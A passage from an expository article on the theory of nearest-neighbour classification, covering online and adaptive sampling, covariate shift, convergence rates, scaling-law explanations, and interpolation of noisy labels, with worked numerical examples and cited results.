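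Such a sequence requires an adversary who can place inputs with unlimited precision. Dasgupta and So study two limits on this precision, using a measure of the size of regions, such as volume within a bounded part of space:

- **Ergodic domination:** for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any region of size below δ receives a share of less than ε of the inputs in the long run.
- **Uniform domination:** for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whatever has happened so far, the next input falls in any given region of size below δ with probability less than ε.

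If the boundary between the classes has size zero, ergodic domination is enough for the mistake rate to go to zero with probability one. As in the argument with 11 pieces, finitely many small balls, each with at most one mistake, cover everything except a region of size below δ near the boundary. All but finitely many mistakes therefore fall in that region, which receives less than a fraction ε of the inputs. The proof doesn't require the inputs to be independent. The alternating sequence violates ergodic domination because every interval around 0, however short, contains all but finitely many of its inputs.

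Uniform domination is a stronger condition. In d-dimensional space, with volume as the measure of size, it makes the mistake rate go to zero for every label function, including the one based on the fat Cantor set. *Nearest neighbor for realizable online classification* (Dasgupta and So, 2023) illustrates limited precision with an adversary who picks a point that Gaussian noise then moves. If the noise on a line has a standard deviation of 0.1, its density is never above 4, so the next input lands in a given interval of length 0.001 with probability at most 0.4%, wherever the adversary aims.

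### Examples that mislead many later inputs

An example in Blanchard's *Universal Online Learning* (2022) shows that ergodic domination is not enough for every label function. The label is 1 for dyadic fractions (whole numbers divided by a power of 2, such as 3/8) and 0 for all other numbers between 0 and 1. The process first draws a random dyadic fraction with a huge denominator. It then produces a run of numbers with label 0, each a quarter as far from that fraction as the one before. The fraction is the nearest neighbour of every number in the run, so the rule wrongly predicts 1 each time. The process then repeats with a new fraction.

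The runs slowly lengthen without limit, and the mistake rate goes to 100%. Yet the share of inputs that fall in any region converges to the region's length, as it would for independent uniform draws. Always predicting 0 would make the mistake rate go to zero.

Blanchard fixes this by deleting a stored example once it has been the nearest neighbour twice. If an input repeats exactly, the rule returns that input's earlier label. Each dyadic fraction can then cause errors on at most two later inputs. For noiseless labels and bounded losses, Blanchard proves that this modified 1-NN rule learns every label function on any process for which some rule can do so.

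Blanchard also identifies these processes. For every way of dividing the space into countably many pieces, the number of pieces that the first T inputs visit must grow more slowly than T. Steve Hanneke had already shown that this condition is necessary. If a process keeps entering new pieces at a steady rate, the labels there could be anything, and no rule can predict them. Hanneke had offered $5,000 for settling whether a rule like Blanchard's exists and $1,000 for settling whether the condition is also sufficient.

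The modified rule still errs every time on the alternating sequence, because each example there serves as nearest neighbour only once and so is never deleted. Since each input in that sequence can lie in its own piece, no rule can learn every label function on it.

A process that reacts to random labels can also create false patterns. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and So (2025), in *Consistency of the kn-nearest neighbor rule under adaptive sampling*, describe a binary search on labels that are coin flips at every input. The search moves right after a 0 and left after a 1, halving its step each time. Every earlier example to the left of the current point therefore has label 0 and every one to the right has label 1, as if there were a perfect threshold. A process based on this idea makes the k-NN rule inconsistent even when k grows at a suitable rate, but the rule is consistent under uniform domination.

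### Examples that the learner selects

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive. A selection method that never selects inputs from some region can leave the 1-NN rule wrong there forever. Dasgupta (2012), in *Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Classification under Selective Sampling*, asked whether a generic change to any selection method would prevent this.

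Goetz and Tewari (2019), in *Not All are Made Equal*, have the learner ignore its selection method at step i with probability pᵢ and draw an input at random instead. These probabilities go to zero, but their sum is infinite. With pᵢ = 1/i, only seven or eight of the first 1,000 examples are random on average.

This is enough for the 1-NN rule if labels are noiseless and the boundary between the classes has probability zero. Almost every input then has a ball around it in which all points share its label, and, as in the earlier proof, a random example eventually lands in that ball. A selected example can replace that example as nearest neighbour only if it is closer to the input, so it is also in the ball and has the same label.

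The result can fail without the condition on the boundary. For the fat Cantor set C, a selection method could select the midpoint of every removed interval, longest first. The first ten rounds of removal give 1,023 midpoints, all with label 0, and every point of C is within about 0.0005 of one of them. The few random examples are rarely closer, so the rule predicts 0 on almost all of C, and its error approaches 1/2 as the process continues.

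Noise can make the outcome worse than guessing. In an example from Goetz and Tewari, each label is 1 with some small probability, say 5%, regardless of the input. The selection method chooses which inputs to label from a very large pool on a line. When it finds a 0, it gets the labels of neighbouring inputs, moving outward in each direction until it reaches a 1. The 0s end up in tight clusters between 1s, where they are the nearest neighbours of almost no new inputs. The 1-NN rule therefore predicts 1 nearly everywhere, and its error approaches 95%. With independent sampling it would be 9.5%, and the Bayes error is 5%.

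*Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification with Selective Sampling* (2013) proves that the rule's predictions converge to the true labels under several methods of selecting inputs, including one based on their distance from the stored examples. In *A Two-Stage Active Learning Algorithm for k-Nearest Neighbors*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2022) give a selection scheme under which a modified k-NN rule converges faster than it would with random sampling, if η is smooth enough and rarely close to 1/2.

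### New inputs from elsewhere

Under covariate shift, the new inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. If no region is more than ten times as probable under the new distribution as under the training distribution, the error is at most ten times as large and still goes to zero. This ratio doesn't always need a fixed limit. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) derives convergence rates for nearest-neighbour estimates that allow extreme inputs to be more common in the new distribution.

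More data does not help in a region the training distribution never covers. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1/2, the new inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 0 below 3/4 and 1 from 3/4 upward. Every stored example has label 0, so 1-NN always predicts 0. Its error on new inputs is 25% at every sample size.

No other rule is guaranteed to avoid such errors without further assumptions. Take two label functions that agree on the training region and differ everywhere else. Both produce the same training data, so a rule makes the same predictions for both, and each prediction outside the region is wrong for at least one of them. If a new input falls outside the region with probability q, the rule's error is at least q/2 for at least one of the functions.

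Having training inputs close by isn't enough either. In Cover's example with rational and irrational numbers, suppose the training inputs come from the uniform distribution and all new inputs are rational. The training inputs get arbitrarily close to every new input, but with probability one they are all irrational and have label 0, so the rule is wrong on every new input.

*Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (2024) proves that, under stronger assumptions, a consistent classifier can exist even if some new inputs lie outside the training region, provided that there is enough training probability near them. The alternative is to collect labels from the new distribution. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) analyses a k-NN classifier that uses a separate k for the poorly covered part of the new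 distribution. The best k for that part depends on the number of labelled examples from the new distribution, not the number from the old one.

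## How much data the rule needs

The proof that the 1-NN error goes to zero shows that, for every realisable distribution and every error tolerance, some sample size is large enough. That size depends on the distribution, and the proof gives no upper bound on it.

### No rule has a guaranteed speed

For any classification rule, any sample size n and any ε > 0, there is a realisable distribution on which the expected error is at least 1/2 − ε. To prove this, Devroye and colleagues take K equally likely inputs and flip a fair coin once for each to fix its label. The sample gives no information about the labels of inputs outside it, so any rule is wrong on half of those inputs, on average over the coin flips. A new input is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 100 million examples and K = 10 billion, this probability is 99%, so the average error is at least 49.5%. At least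 one way of labelling the inputs must therefore give an expected error of 49.5% or more.

This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe it, every rule has an average error of 50% on inputs outside the sample, taken over all possible labellings of a finite set. This is because a rule that does well on one labelling of those inputs does equally badly on the opposite one. The theorem is compatible with consistency because n is fixed before the distribution is chosen. If K stays at 10 billion while the sample grows to 100 billion, only about 0.005% of inputs are still missing from the sample, and a rule that memorises is right on all the others. But without knowing K, nobody can say in advance how large a sample is enough.

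No classification rule guarantees that its error eventually falls at a rate such as c/n on every distribution, even if the constant c can depend on the distribution. This follows from the slow-rate theorem, also in the textbook by Devroye and colleagues. For any rule and any sequence a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ ... that goes to zero and starts at 1/16 or below, there is a single realisable distribution on which the rule's expected error is at least aₙ for every n. If aₙ = 1/(16 + log₁₀ n), for example, the expected error on that distribution is still at least 4% after a billion examples and can't fall below 1% before n = 10⁸⁴.

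The proof again uses coin-flip labels, now on the inputs 1, 2, 3, ..., whose probabilities decrease very slowly. A sample of size n contains at most n different inputs, so the inputs it misses have at least the combined probability of n + 1, n + 2, and so on. Devroye and colleagues choose the probabilities so that this is at least 8aₙ for every n. The rule is wrong on about half of the missing probability, or at least 4aₙ. The probabilities are also spread so evenly that the error falls below 2aₙ with probability at most e⁻²ⁿ. Added over all n, these bounds come to less than 16%, so with probability at least 84% the error is at least 2aₙ at every sample size. This probability is an average over the random labellings, so at least one fixed labelling also reaches 84%. Its expected error is at least 0.84 × 2aₙ, which is more than aₙ.

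A guaranteed speed needs assumptions about the inputs and the labels together, or a much stronger restriction on the labels than a simple shape for the classes. Assumptions about the inputs alone don't help, because the theorem also holds for uniform inputs on the interval from 0 to 1. The interval can be cut into pieces with the required probabilities, and each piece labelled by a coin flip. A simple shape for the classes isn't enough either. Suppose the inputs with label 1 must form a convex region in the plane. If the numbered inputs are points on a circle, then for any labelling, the region whose corners are the points with label 1 contains none of the others, so convexity rules out no labelling.

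*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) studies such restrictions, where a learner is given a class of functions that contains the true one. It shows that the best guaranteed rate for any class is either at least as fast as 1/n or arbitrarily slow. Thresholds on a line can be learned at a rate of 1/n, with a constant that depends on the distribution. When the class contains all functions on the line, every learner can be arbitrarily slow.

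### The usual rate

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and a smooth boundary separates the classes. The rule can misclassify an input only if its nearest neighbour lies across the boundary, so nearly all errors fall in a strip about as wide as the typical distance to the nearest neighbour. Halving that distance takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples, because halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2ᵈ. With n examples, the distance therefore shrinks like n^(−1/d), and the error shrinks with it.

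The constant is also easy to find when the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of these distances. An input at distance t from the boundary gets the wrong label if its nearest neighbour is more than t away in the direction across the boundary. Adding this up over all t on both sides gives

E[Lₙ] ≈ (area of the boundary) × (average distance from an input to its nearest neighbour, measured perpendicular to the boundary).

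In one dimension the average distance is 1/(2n), which matches the error in the threshold example. In two dimensions it is 1/(π√n). The disc of radius 1/4 from the earlier example has a circumference of π/2, so the error there is about 1/(2√n), or 5% at n = 100 and 0.5% at n = 10,000.

For a flat boundary that cuts the cube in half, the formula gives these approximate sample sizes:

| Dimension | Examples for an error of 1% | Factor needed to halve the error |
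|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹³ | 1,024 |
| 100 | 10¹³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The number of examples the 1-nearest-neighbour rule needs can grow rapidly with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels has 100 dimensions. When the boundary between classes is flat, a learner that looked only for flat boundaries would need far fewer examples.

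Published rates often require η to be smooth instead, which suits noisy labels. Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2014), in *Classification with the Nearest Neighbor Rule in General Finite Dimensional Spaces*, assume that η changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and that inputs with η within ε of 1/2 have probability at most a constant times ε^α. If the density of the inputs is also bounded away from zero on a bounded region, the k-NN rule with a suitable k that grows with n exceeds the Bayes error by at most a constant times n^(−(1+α)/(2+d)), and no rule has a better guaranteed rate. For d = 10 and α = 1, halving this bound takes 64 times the data. These assumptions exclude realisable data in which the classes touch, because η then jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

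### Closeness measured by probability

The cube calculation treats every region alike, but real inputs are often dense in some places and sparse in others. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2014) replaces distance with probability. A ball around each input x grows until it has probability p. If practically all inputs in the ball have the same label as x, x is in the effective interior of its class. All other inputs form the effective boundary, ∂ₚ.

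As in the proof for constant labels, the rule misclassifies an input outside ∂ₚ with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p, the expected error is therefore at most

P(X is in ∂ₚ) + (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the threshold example, a ball of probability p has radius p/2, so ∂ₚ is an interval of length p around 1/2. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.1%, the bound is about 0.1%, while the true error is 0.005%.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta prove a version that limits how often the sample is bad. For realisable data and any δ between 0 and 1, the 1-NN error is at most δ + P(X is in ∂ₚ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where

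p = (1 + 2(1 + √2) ln(2/δ)) / n.

For the same threshold and sample size, δ = 0.1% gives p = 0.38%, so the error is below 0.5% in at least 99.9% of samples. The corresponding p for the k-NN rule rises with k, so this bound is best at k = 1. That fits the example of two distant balls, where voting among three neighbours only increased the error.

The bound doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are. If labels alternate every 0.001 units in a region where inputs are a thousand times as dense as elsewhere, the rule learns that region as easily as one of ordinary density where labels alternate every unit. For uniform inputs in d dimensions, a ball of probability p has a radius proportional to p^(1/d), so the bound again gives the n^(−1/d) rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

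However, the bound is never useful on the fat Cantor set. No ball around a point of C has a constant label, so all of C lies in ∂ₚ for every p, and the bound stays above 1/2 while the error goes to zero.

Convergence can also be faster than 1/n when the limiting error isn't zero. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta cite a 1968 result of Cover's that, for inputs on a line, the 1-NN error approaches its limit at a rate of 1/n² if the densities of both classes are smooth enough. The earlier example with η(x) = x converges at this rate, since its error exceeds 1/3 by about 3/(2n²).

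### A gap between the classes

Suppose that any two inputs with different labels are at least a distance g apart, and that we cut the space into N pieces, each less than g across. As in the online setting, a new input gets the right label if its piece already contains an example. For a piece with probability q, the chance that the new input lands in it but none of the n examples do is q(1 − q)ⁿ. This is never more than 1/(en), or about 0.37/n. Summing over the pieces, the expected error is at most about 0.37N/n for every distribution with such a gap. With the 11 pieces from the earlier example and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.4%.

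The rate is now 1/n in every dimension, but N grows exponentially with d. For a gap of 0.1 in the ten-dimensional cube, this argument needs about 10¹⁵ pieces, so the bound is useless until n is at least that large. Part of this data requirement is unavoidable. A grid with 11 points along each side of the cube has about 26 billion points, all at least 0.1 apart. However they are labelled, the gap is at least 0.1, so by the no-free-lunch argument every rule needs billions of examples to be sure of doing well.

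*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) gives a similar result for general metric spaces. It replaces d with the doubling dimension, which is D if 2ᴰ balls of half the radius can cover any ball. An older analysis assumed that η changes by at most L per unit of distance, and bounded the excess of the 1-NN error over twice the Bayes error by a multiple of n^(−1/(D+1)). For realisable data, this assumption means that the classes are at least 1/L apart. The 2013 paper shows that in this case the error falls roughly as 1/n once n passes about (L × diameter)ᴰ, where the diameter is the largest distance in the space.

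On any one distribution with finitely many pieces, the error eventually falls even faster, because a piece with positive probability q contains no training points with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, the error for the two distant balls is 1/2ⁿ.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Photographs of one object on a turntable may have a million pixels, but if only the angle changes, they lie on a curve. The probability that a new photograph falls within a small distance r of a given one is then roughly proportional to r, whereas for uniform inputs in d dimensions it would be proportional to rᵈ. If the label changes at a few angles, the 1-NN error falls as 1/n, as it does on a line. More generally, the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is the dimension of the surface the inputs lie on, instead of d. The rule needs no description of the surface. If the inputs lie only near it,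 the lower dimension determines the rate until the distance between neighbours is about as small as the distance from the inputs to the surface.

Some researchers have used the same idea to explain neural scaling laws, the observation that a network's loss often falls as a power of its size or the amount of training data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) suggested that a network with N parameters divides a d-dimensional surface into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network fits a linear function in each region, its predictions are off by about the square of the width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). This matched small networks trained to imitate random networks with a chosen number of inputs. For early GPT-type language models, setting 4/d equal to the observed exponent of 0.076 implied a dimension of about 53,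 but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the number of training examples, n, using the fact that the distance to the nearest example shrinks as n^(−1/d). The match was again good for imitation tasks but less clear for standard image datasets.

The proposal still has supporters. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives exponents for language models from the estimated dimension of their word representations and compares them with the exponents of trained models. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) infers the dimension by dividing 2 by the exponent, which gives about 26 or 5.7 for language, depending on which published scaling curve one uses. Sharma and Kaplan got 53 from the same exponent that gives 26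 here, so the inferred dimension depends heavily on the theory. The dimension is also difficult to measure directly. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) shows that common estimators are heavily biased in high dimensions and don't track the true dimension of a network's internal representations.

For language there is also doubt about whether a surface exists at all. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that sequences of discrete tokens (words or parts of words) have no obvious one, and studies scaling laws in networks trained on random walks on graphs. A theory from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, does without intrinsic dimension. It uses two measurable properties of text:

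- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the n before it, approaches its limit as n^(−γ).

With P training tokens, random noise hides correlations weaker than about 1/√P, so a model can use context only up to a length of about P^(1/(2β)). The excess loss then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). This predicted exponent closely matched those of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues state that no earlier theory had predicted such an exponent for modern language models. Intrinsic dimension still explains the 1-NN rate, but it is no longer the leading quantitative account of how language models scale.

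### Parity of ten bits

The rule can need a lot of data even for a simple function. Let the inputs be the 1,024 strings of ten bits, all equally likely, and let the label be 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. The distance between two strings is the number of places where they differ. Changing one bit always changes the label, so all ten strings at distance 1 from an input have the opposite label.

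After 512 random draws, a given string is missing from the sample with probability (1 − 1/1024)⁵¹², or about 61%. For 99.3% of missing strings, the sample contains at least one of the ten strings at distance 1, and the rule copies that neighbour's label, which is wrong. The remaining missing strings almost always have a nearest neighbour at distance 2, which has the right label. The total error is about 60%. The lookup table described earlier would have an error of only 30%, because its default answer of 0 is right for half of the missing strings.

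At first, more data makes the rule worse. With one stored example, the error is 50%. It rises to about 72% near n = 245, because the chance of having a stored example at distance 1 grows faster than the share of strings stored. After 5,120 draws the error falls to 0.7%, because only 0.7% of strings are still missing from the sample. The rule succeeds by storing almost every input, and its predictions for the rest are still nearly all wrong.

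The effective boundary shows the same pattern. When p is at most 1/1024, a ball of probability p contains only the string at its centre, so ∂ₚ is empty. When p is larger, the ball also contains ten strings with the wrong label, so ∂ₚ includes every input. This gives a bound on the expected error of (1 − 1/1024)ⁿ, which is the expected share of strings missing from the training data.

With 30 bits there are about a billion strings, and the rule needs about five billion draws to reach an error of 1%. A learner that assumes the label is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits can find the subset by solving linear equations, usually with only a few more than 30 examples.

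Another solution is to measure the distance between two strings as the difference between their numbers of ones. Strings with the same number of ones then count as identical, and they always share a label. After 512 draws from the ten-bit strings, the sample contains nearly every possible number of ones, and the error is about 0.1%. This distance works because whoever chose it already knew that only the number of ones matters.

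### One example from each class

In *Extreme classification*, Bleakley and Ramdas (2026) study what can be learned from a single example of each of two classes. The new input is equally likely to come from either class, so random guessing is right half the time. They prove that the 1-NN rule does better than this if both classes have Gaussian distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix, in any number of dimensions. In one dimension, the rule also beats random guessing for any two different Gaussians, even if they differ only in variance.

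The rule can beat chance overall without beating it within each class. When the classes have means of 0 and 0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.5, the rule is right on 50.8% of inputs overall but only 44.6% of those from the class with the larger variance. For other distributions, it can do worse than chance overall. Bleakley and Ramdas give an example in which the first class takes the values 2, 5 and 7 with probabilities 25%, 15% and 60%, and the second takes 0, 4 and 7 with probabilities 14%, 24% and 62%. The rule is right 49.173% of the time in this example.

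The classes in that example overlap, but the same thing can happen with realisable data. Take the parity of three bits, with all eight strings equally likely. The rule is right if the stored example of the correct class is the new string itself, which has probability 1/4. Otherwise that example is at distance 2, and the rule is right only if the example of the other class is at distance 3, which also has probability 1/4. The rule is therefore right with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4, or 43.75%.

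Other rules avoid this failure. One uses a similarity score between 0 and 1, such as a Gaussian function of distance, and chooses the first class with probability

1/2 + (similarity to the first example − similarity to the second) / 2.

Bleakley and Ramdas prove that this rule beats chance for every pair of different distributions in d-dimensional space, and construct deterministic rules that do the same. No rule can do this if one class is more common than the other and the learner doesn't know by how much.

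Even in the balanced case, the advantage can be arbitrarily small. For example, a coin flip could assign each of a billion equally likely inputs to one of two classes. A new input would then almost never match either stored example, so on average no rule would do noticeably better than guessing.

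## What fitting every label costs when labels are noisy

Suppose a fixed function gives every input a true label, but noise flips 10% of labels at random, both in the training sample and among new inputs. The best classifier always outputs the true label and has 10% error. The 1-NN rule's error approaches the limit derived earlier, E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))], which here equals 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

Let q be the share of new inputs on which a classifier disagrees with the true label. The classifier's error is 10% where it agrees and 90% where it disagrees, so its overall error is 10% + 80% × q. For the 1-NN rule, q tends to 10%, because the rule copies the nearest neighbour's label and 10% of labels are wrong.

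### Voting among more neighbours

The k-NN rule outputs a wrong label only if noise has flipped most of the k labels that vote. With 10% flips and so much data that all k neighbours have the same true label as the input, the figures are:

| k | Disagreement with the true label (q) | Error on new inputs | Error on the training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
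| 5 | 0.86% | 10.7% | 9.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10.02% | 10.0% |

The k-NN rule makes fewer errors on new inputs because correctly labelled neighbours outvote those with flipped labels. For the same reason, it stops reproducing the flipped labels in the training sample. At k = 11 it gives nearly every training input its true label, so its predictions differ from almost all of the 10% of training labels that are wrong.

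No fixed k removes the excess error on every distribution. If noise flips 45% of labels, a majority vote of 11 neighbours is still wrong 37% of the time. Stone's conditions therefore require k to grow without limit. They also require k/n to go to zero, so that the neighbours stay close to the input. Suppose inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and only those between 0.45 and 0.55 have true label 1. With k = n/4, the neighbours span at least 1/4 of the interval. At most 40% of that span has true label 1, so the rule always outputs 0. With k = √n, the neighbours span about 1% of the interval at n = 10,000 and less as n grows.

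Kontorovich and Weiss (2018), in *A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier*, quote a bound that contains both effects. If η changes by at most s per unit of distance, the expected error of the k-NN rule is at most

(1 + √(8/k)) R* + (6s + k) / n^(1/(D+1)),

where R* is the Bayes error, D is the doubling dimension and the largest distance in the space is 1. The term with R* shrinks as k rises, and the other term grows. The best k depends on R* and s, which the learner doesn't know, so in practice people choose k by testing several values on held-out data.

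### Rules that fit every label and still average

The k-NN rule stops fitting every training label as it approaches the Bayes error, but other rules fit them all and still approach it. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) give each of the k nearest neighbours a weight of t^(−δ), where t is the neighbour's distance from the input divided by the distance to the (k+1)-th neighbour. The rule outputs 1 if the neighbours with label 1 have more than half of the total weight. A neighbour's weight becomes infinite as its distance goes to zero, so the rule interpolates, outputting the stored label at every training input.

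A flipped label changes the prediction only very close to its own input. Suppose the inputs lie in the plane, δ = 1/2, k = 100, the true label is 0, and noise has flipped the labels of 10 of the 100 neighbours to 1. For neighbours spread evenly over a disc, the average weight is 4/3, so the 90 correct neighbours have a total weight of about 120 and nine of the flipped ones have about 12. The remaining flipped neighbour changes the prediction only if its weight exceeds the difference, 108. This requires t to be below 1/108², which holds on about one part in 136 million of the disc. Under the 1-NN rule, each of the 100 examples would determine the prediction on about a hundredth of the disc.

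For this example with uniform inputs, a theorem of Belkin and colleagues implies that the rule disagrees with the best classifier with probability at most

P(X is in ∂ₚ) + e^(−k/4) + 2/k, with p = 2k/n.

Here ∂ₚ is again the set of inputs for which a ball of probability p reaches the other class. The bound goes to zero under Stone's conditions on k. At k = 1,000, the last two terms add up to 0.2%. So the rule's error approaches 10% on new inputs while its training error stays at zero.

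This analysis requires the exponent δ to be below d/2, because otherwise the variance of a weight is infinite and a single neighbour can outweigh the rest too often. The condition is easier to meet in higher dimensions. If η changes at a bounded rate, the mean squared error of the weighted average as an estimate of η falls as n^(−2/(2+d)) for a suitable k, and no method has a better guaranteed rate. Interpolating noisy labels therefore needn't slow convergence by more than a constant factor.

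A second rule in the same paper partly averages out label noise. It divides the space into simplices (triangles in the plane) with training inputs at the corners, and interpolates the labels linearly inside each one. If one corner of an equilateral triangle has a flipped label, the rule outputs that label on a quarter of the triangle, and 1-NN does so on a third. In ten dimensions, the corresponding shares are 1/1,024 and 1/11. With 10% of labels flipped, the rule's limiting error is 18% in one dimension, where it matches 1-NN between stored inputs, 16.6% in two and 10.8% in ten. The error never reaches 10% in a fixed dimension, because the number of labels averaged for each prediction doesn't grow with the sample.

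An interpolating classifier is unavoidably wrong about the true label at every training input whose label was flipped. If noise can flip labels everywhere, such inputs eventually appear in every region as the training set grows. Every input then has a misclassified point arbitrarily close to it, even when the total probability of misclassified points goes to zero. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this is one source of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a classifier mislabel them. The argument depends on flipped labels, so it gives no reason to expect nearby misclassified points on realisable data, except near the boundary between classes.

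### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In 2022 Neil Mallinar and colleagues proposed three classes for rules that interpolate noisy labels. Overfitting is benign if the error converges to the Bayes error, tempered if it converges to something worse but still better than chance, and catastrophic if it converges to chance. The weighted-neighbour rules of Belkin and colleagues are benign. The 1-NN rule is tempered, since its error converges to at most twice the Bayes error.

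*Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) instead calls a rule catastrophic if, for some distribution, its disagreement with the true labels stays above a positive constant however rare the flips are. If 20% of inputs have true label 1, the lookup table from the first section outputs 0 for practically every new input and is wrong about 20% of them, even if noise flips only one label in a million. The table is therefore catastrophic under this definition, but tempered under the 2022 definition because it does better than chance.

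They study a rule in which every stored example votes with weight 1/distance^β. The rule interpolates for every β above zero, but its behaviour changes at β = d. This is because the i-th nearest example lies at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so its weight is roughly proportional to i^(−β/d).

With β = 2d, the weights are about 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. They sum to 1.64, so the nearest example has 61% of the total weight, more than all the others combined. The actual weights vary around these values, but for any β above d a limited number of neighbours decides nearly every vote. If noise flips a share p of labels, overfitting is therefore tempered. The rule's disagreement with the true labels is at most a constant times p times a power of log(1/p), but it can't go to zero because noise sometimes flips the labels of all the neighbours that decide a vote.

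With β = d, the weights are about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, like ln n, so no fixed number of neighbours keeps a majority of the weight. The farthest 90% of examples have a combined weight of only about ln 10, or 2.3, which becomes a negligible share of the total as n grows. Devroye, Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved in 1998 that this version is consistent, so its overfitting is benign.

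When β is below d, distant examples have most of the weight. At β = d/2, for example, the nearest 1% of the sample has only about 10% of it. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the rule overfits catastrophically whenever β is below d, and they illustrate this on a line. One class has 10% of the inputs, spread evenly between 0 and 1/4, and the other has 90%, spread evenly between 3/4 and 1. At β = 1/2 and the input 1/8, each class's total weight divided by the number of all stored examples is 0.57 for the small class and 1.04 for the large one. The large class outvotes the small one there and everywhere else between 0 and 1/4, so the rule is wrong on 10% of inputs. Flips reduce the net vote of both classes by the same factor, so they don't change the outcome. In simulations with 2,000 examples, the disagreement quickly reached 10% as β fell below 1, at every noise level tested.

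Even with no flipped labels, the same calculation misclassifies the whole small class, which the 1-NN rule would classify correctly. Belkin and colleagues also use exponents below d, but in their rule only the k nearest examples vote, so the distant class doesn't affect the prediction.

When the inputs lie on a surface, the best exponent seems to depend on the dimension of the surface rather than that of the surrounding space. For points on a sphere, which is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, the best exponent in the simulations was 2. If the surface's dimension is unknown, it is safer to guess high, because too large an exponent leads only to tempered overfitting.

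### Stored noise and expressed noise

All these rules fit the training labels equally well, so neither the training error nor the amount of memorised noise can explain why some do better than others. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, makes this precise with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A label has 1 bit of entropy if noise flips it with probability 50%, 0.72 bits at 20%, and 0.47 bits at 10%.

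Running an interpolating model on its training inputs recovers all the training labels. The model therefore stores all the information in the labels that the inputs don't already provide. For n independent examples this is n × H(Y|X) bits, where H(Y|X) is the average entropy of a label once its input is known. The amount is the same for every interpolating learner, however well it generalises. For realisable data it is zero, even for the 1-NN rule, because the inputs already determine the labels. The quantity therefore measures only memorised noise.

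Learners differ in how much the noise affects their predictions on new inputs. To measure this, Nikolaou fixes an input x, imagines training the learner repeatedly on fresh samples, and takes the entropy of its prediction at x. This entropy, the expressed information, is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction and 1 bit if the prediction is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

The paper's running example has a number Z from 0 to 7 and 16 irrelevant random bits as its input. The true label is 1 if Z is at least 4. Noise flips the label with probability 20% if Z is even and 10% if it is odd, so the Bayes error is 15% and H(Y|X) is about 0.6 bits. With n = 4,096, an interpolating learner stores about 2,440 bits of noise. Nikolaou trained five learners on such samples:

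| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed memoriser | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| 1-NN rule | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

Their training error is 0.1% rather than zero because some examples have the same input but different labels. With 524,288 possible inputs, about 16 pairs of examples share an input, and the labels conflict in about four of these pairs.

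Choosing the less likely label at x instead of the more likely one raises the error there by |2η(x) − 1|. Any learner's expected excess error is the average over x of this increase times the probability that the learner chooses the less likely label. In the limit, the 1-NN rule chooses the less likely label whenever noise has flipped the label it copies. This adds 0.6 × 20% for even Z and 0.8 × 10% for odd Z, so the average excess is 0.10. The measured excess of 0.125 is higher, probably because 4,096 examples cover less than 1% of the possible inputs, so the nearest neighbour usually differs from the new input and can have a different true label.

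The constructed memoriser keeps a lookup table of all training labels. For an input in the table it returns the stored label, and for any other input it takes a majority vote among the roughly 512 examples with the same Z, which noise practically never changes. Only about 0.8% of new inputs are in the table, and copying a noisy label adds 0.10 to the error on average, so the expected excess error is about 0.0008, which matches the measured 0.001. The memoriser proves that a learner can store every noisy label with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs, but its designer had to know that only Z matters.

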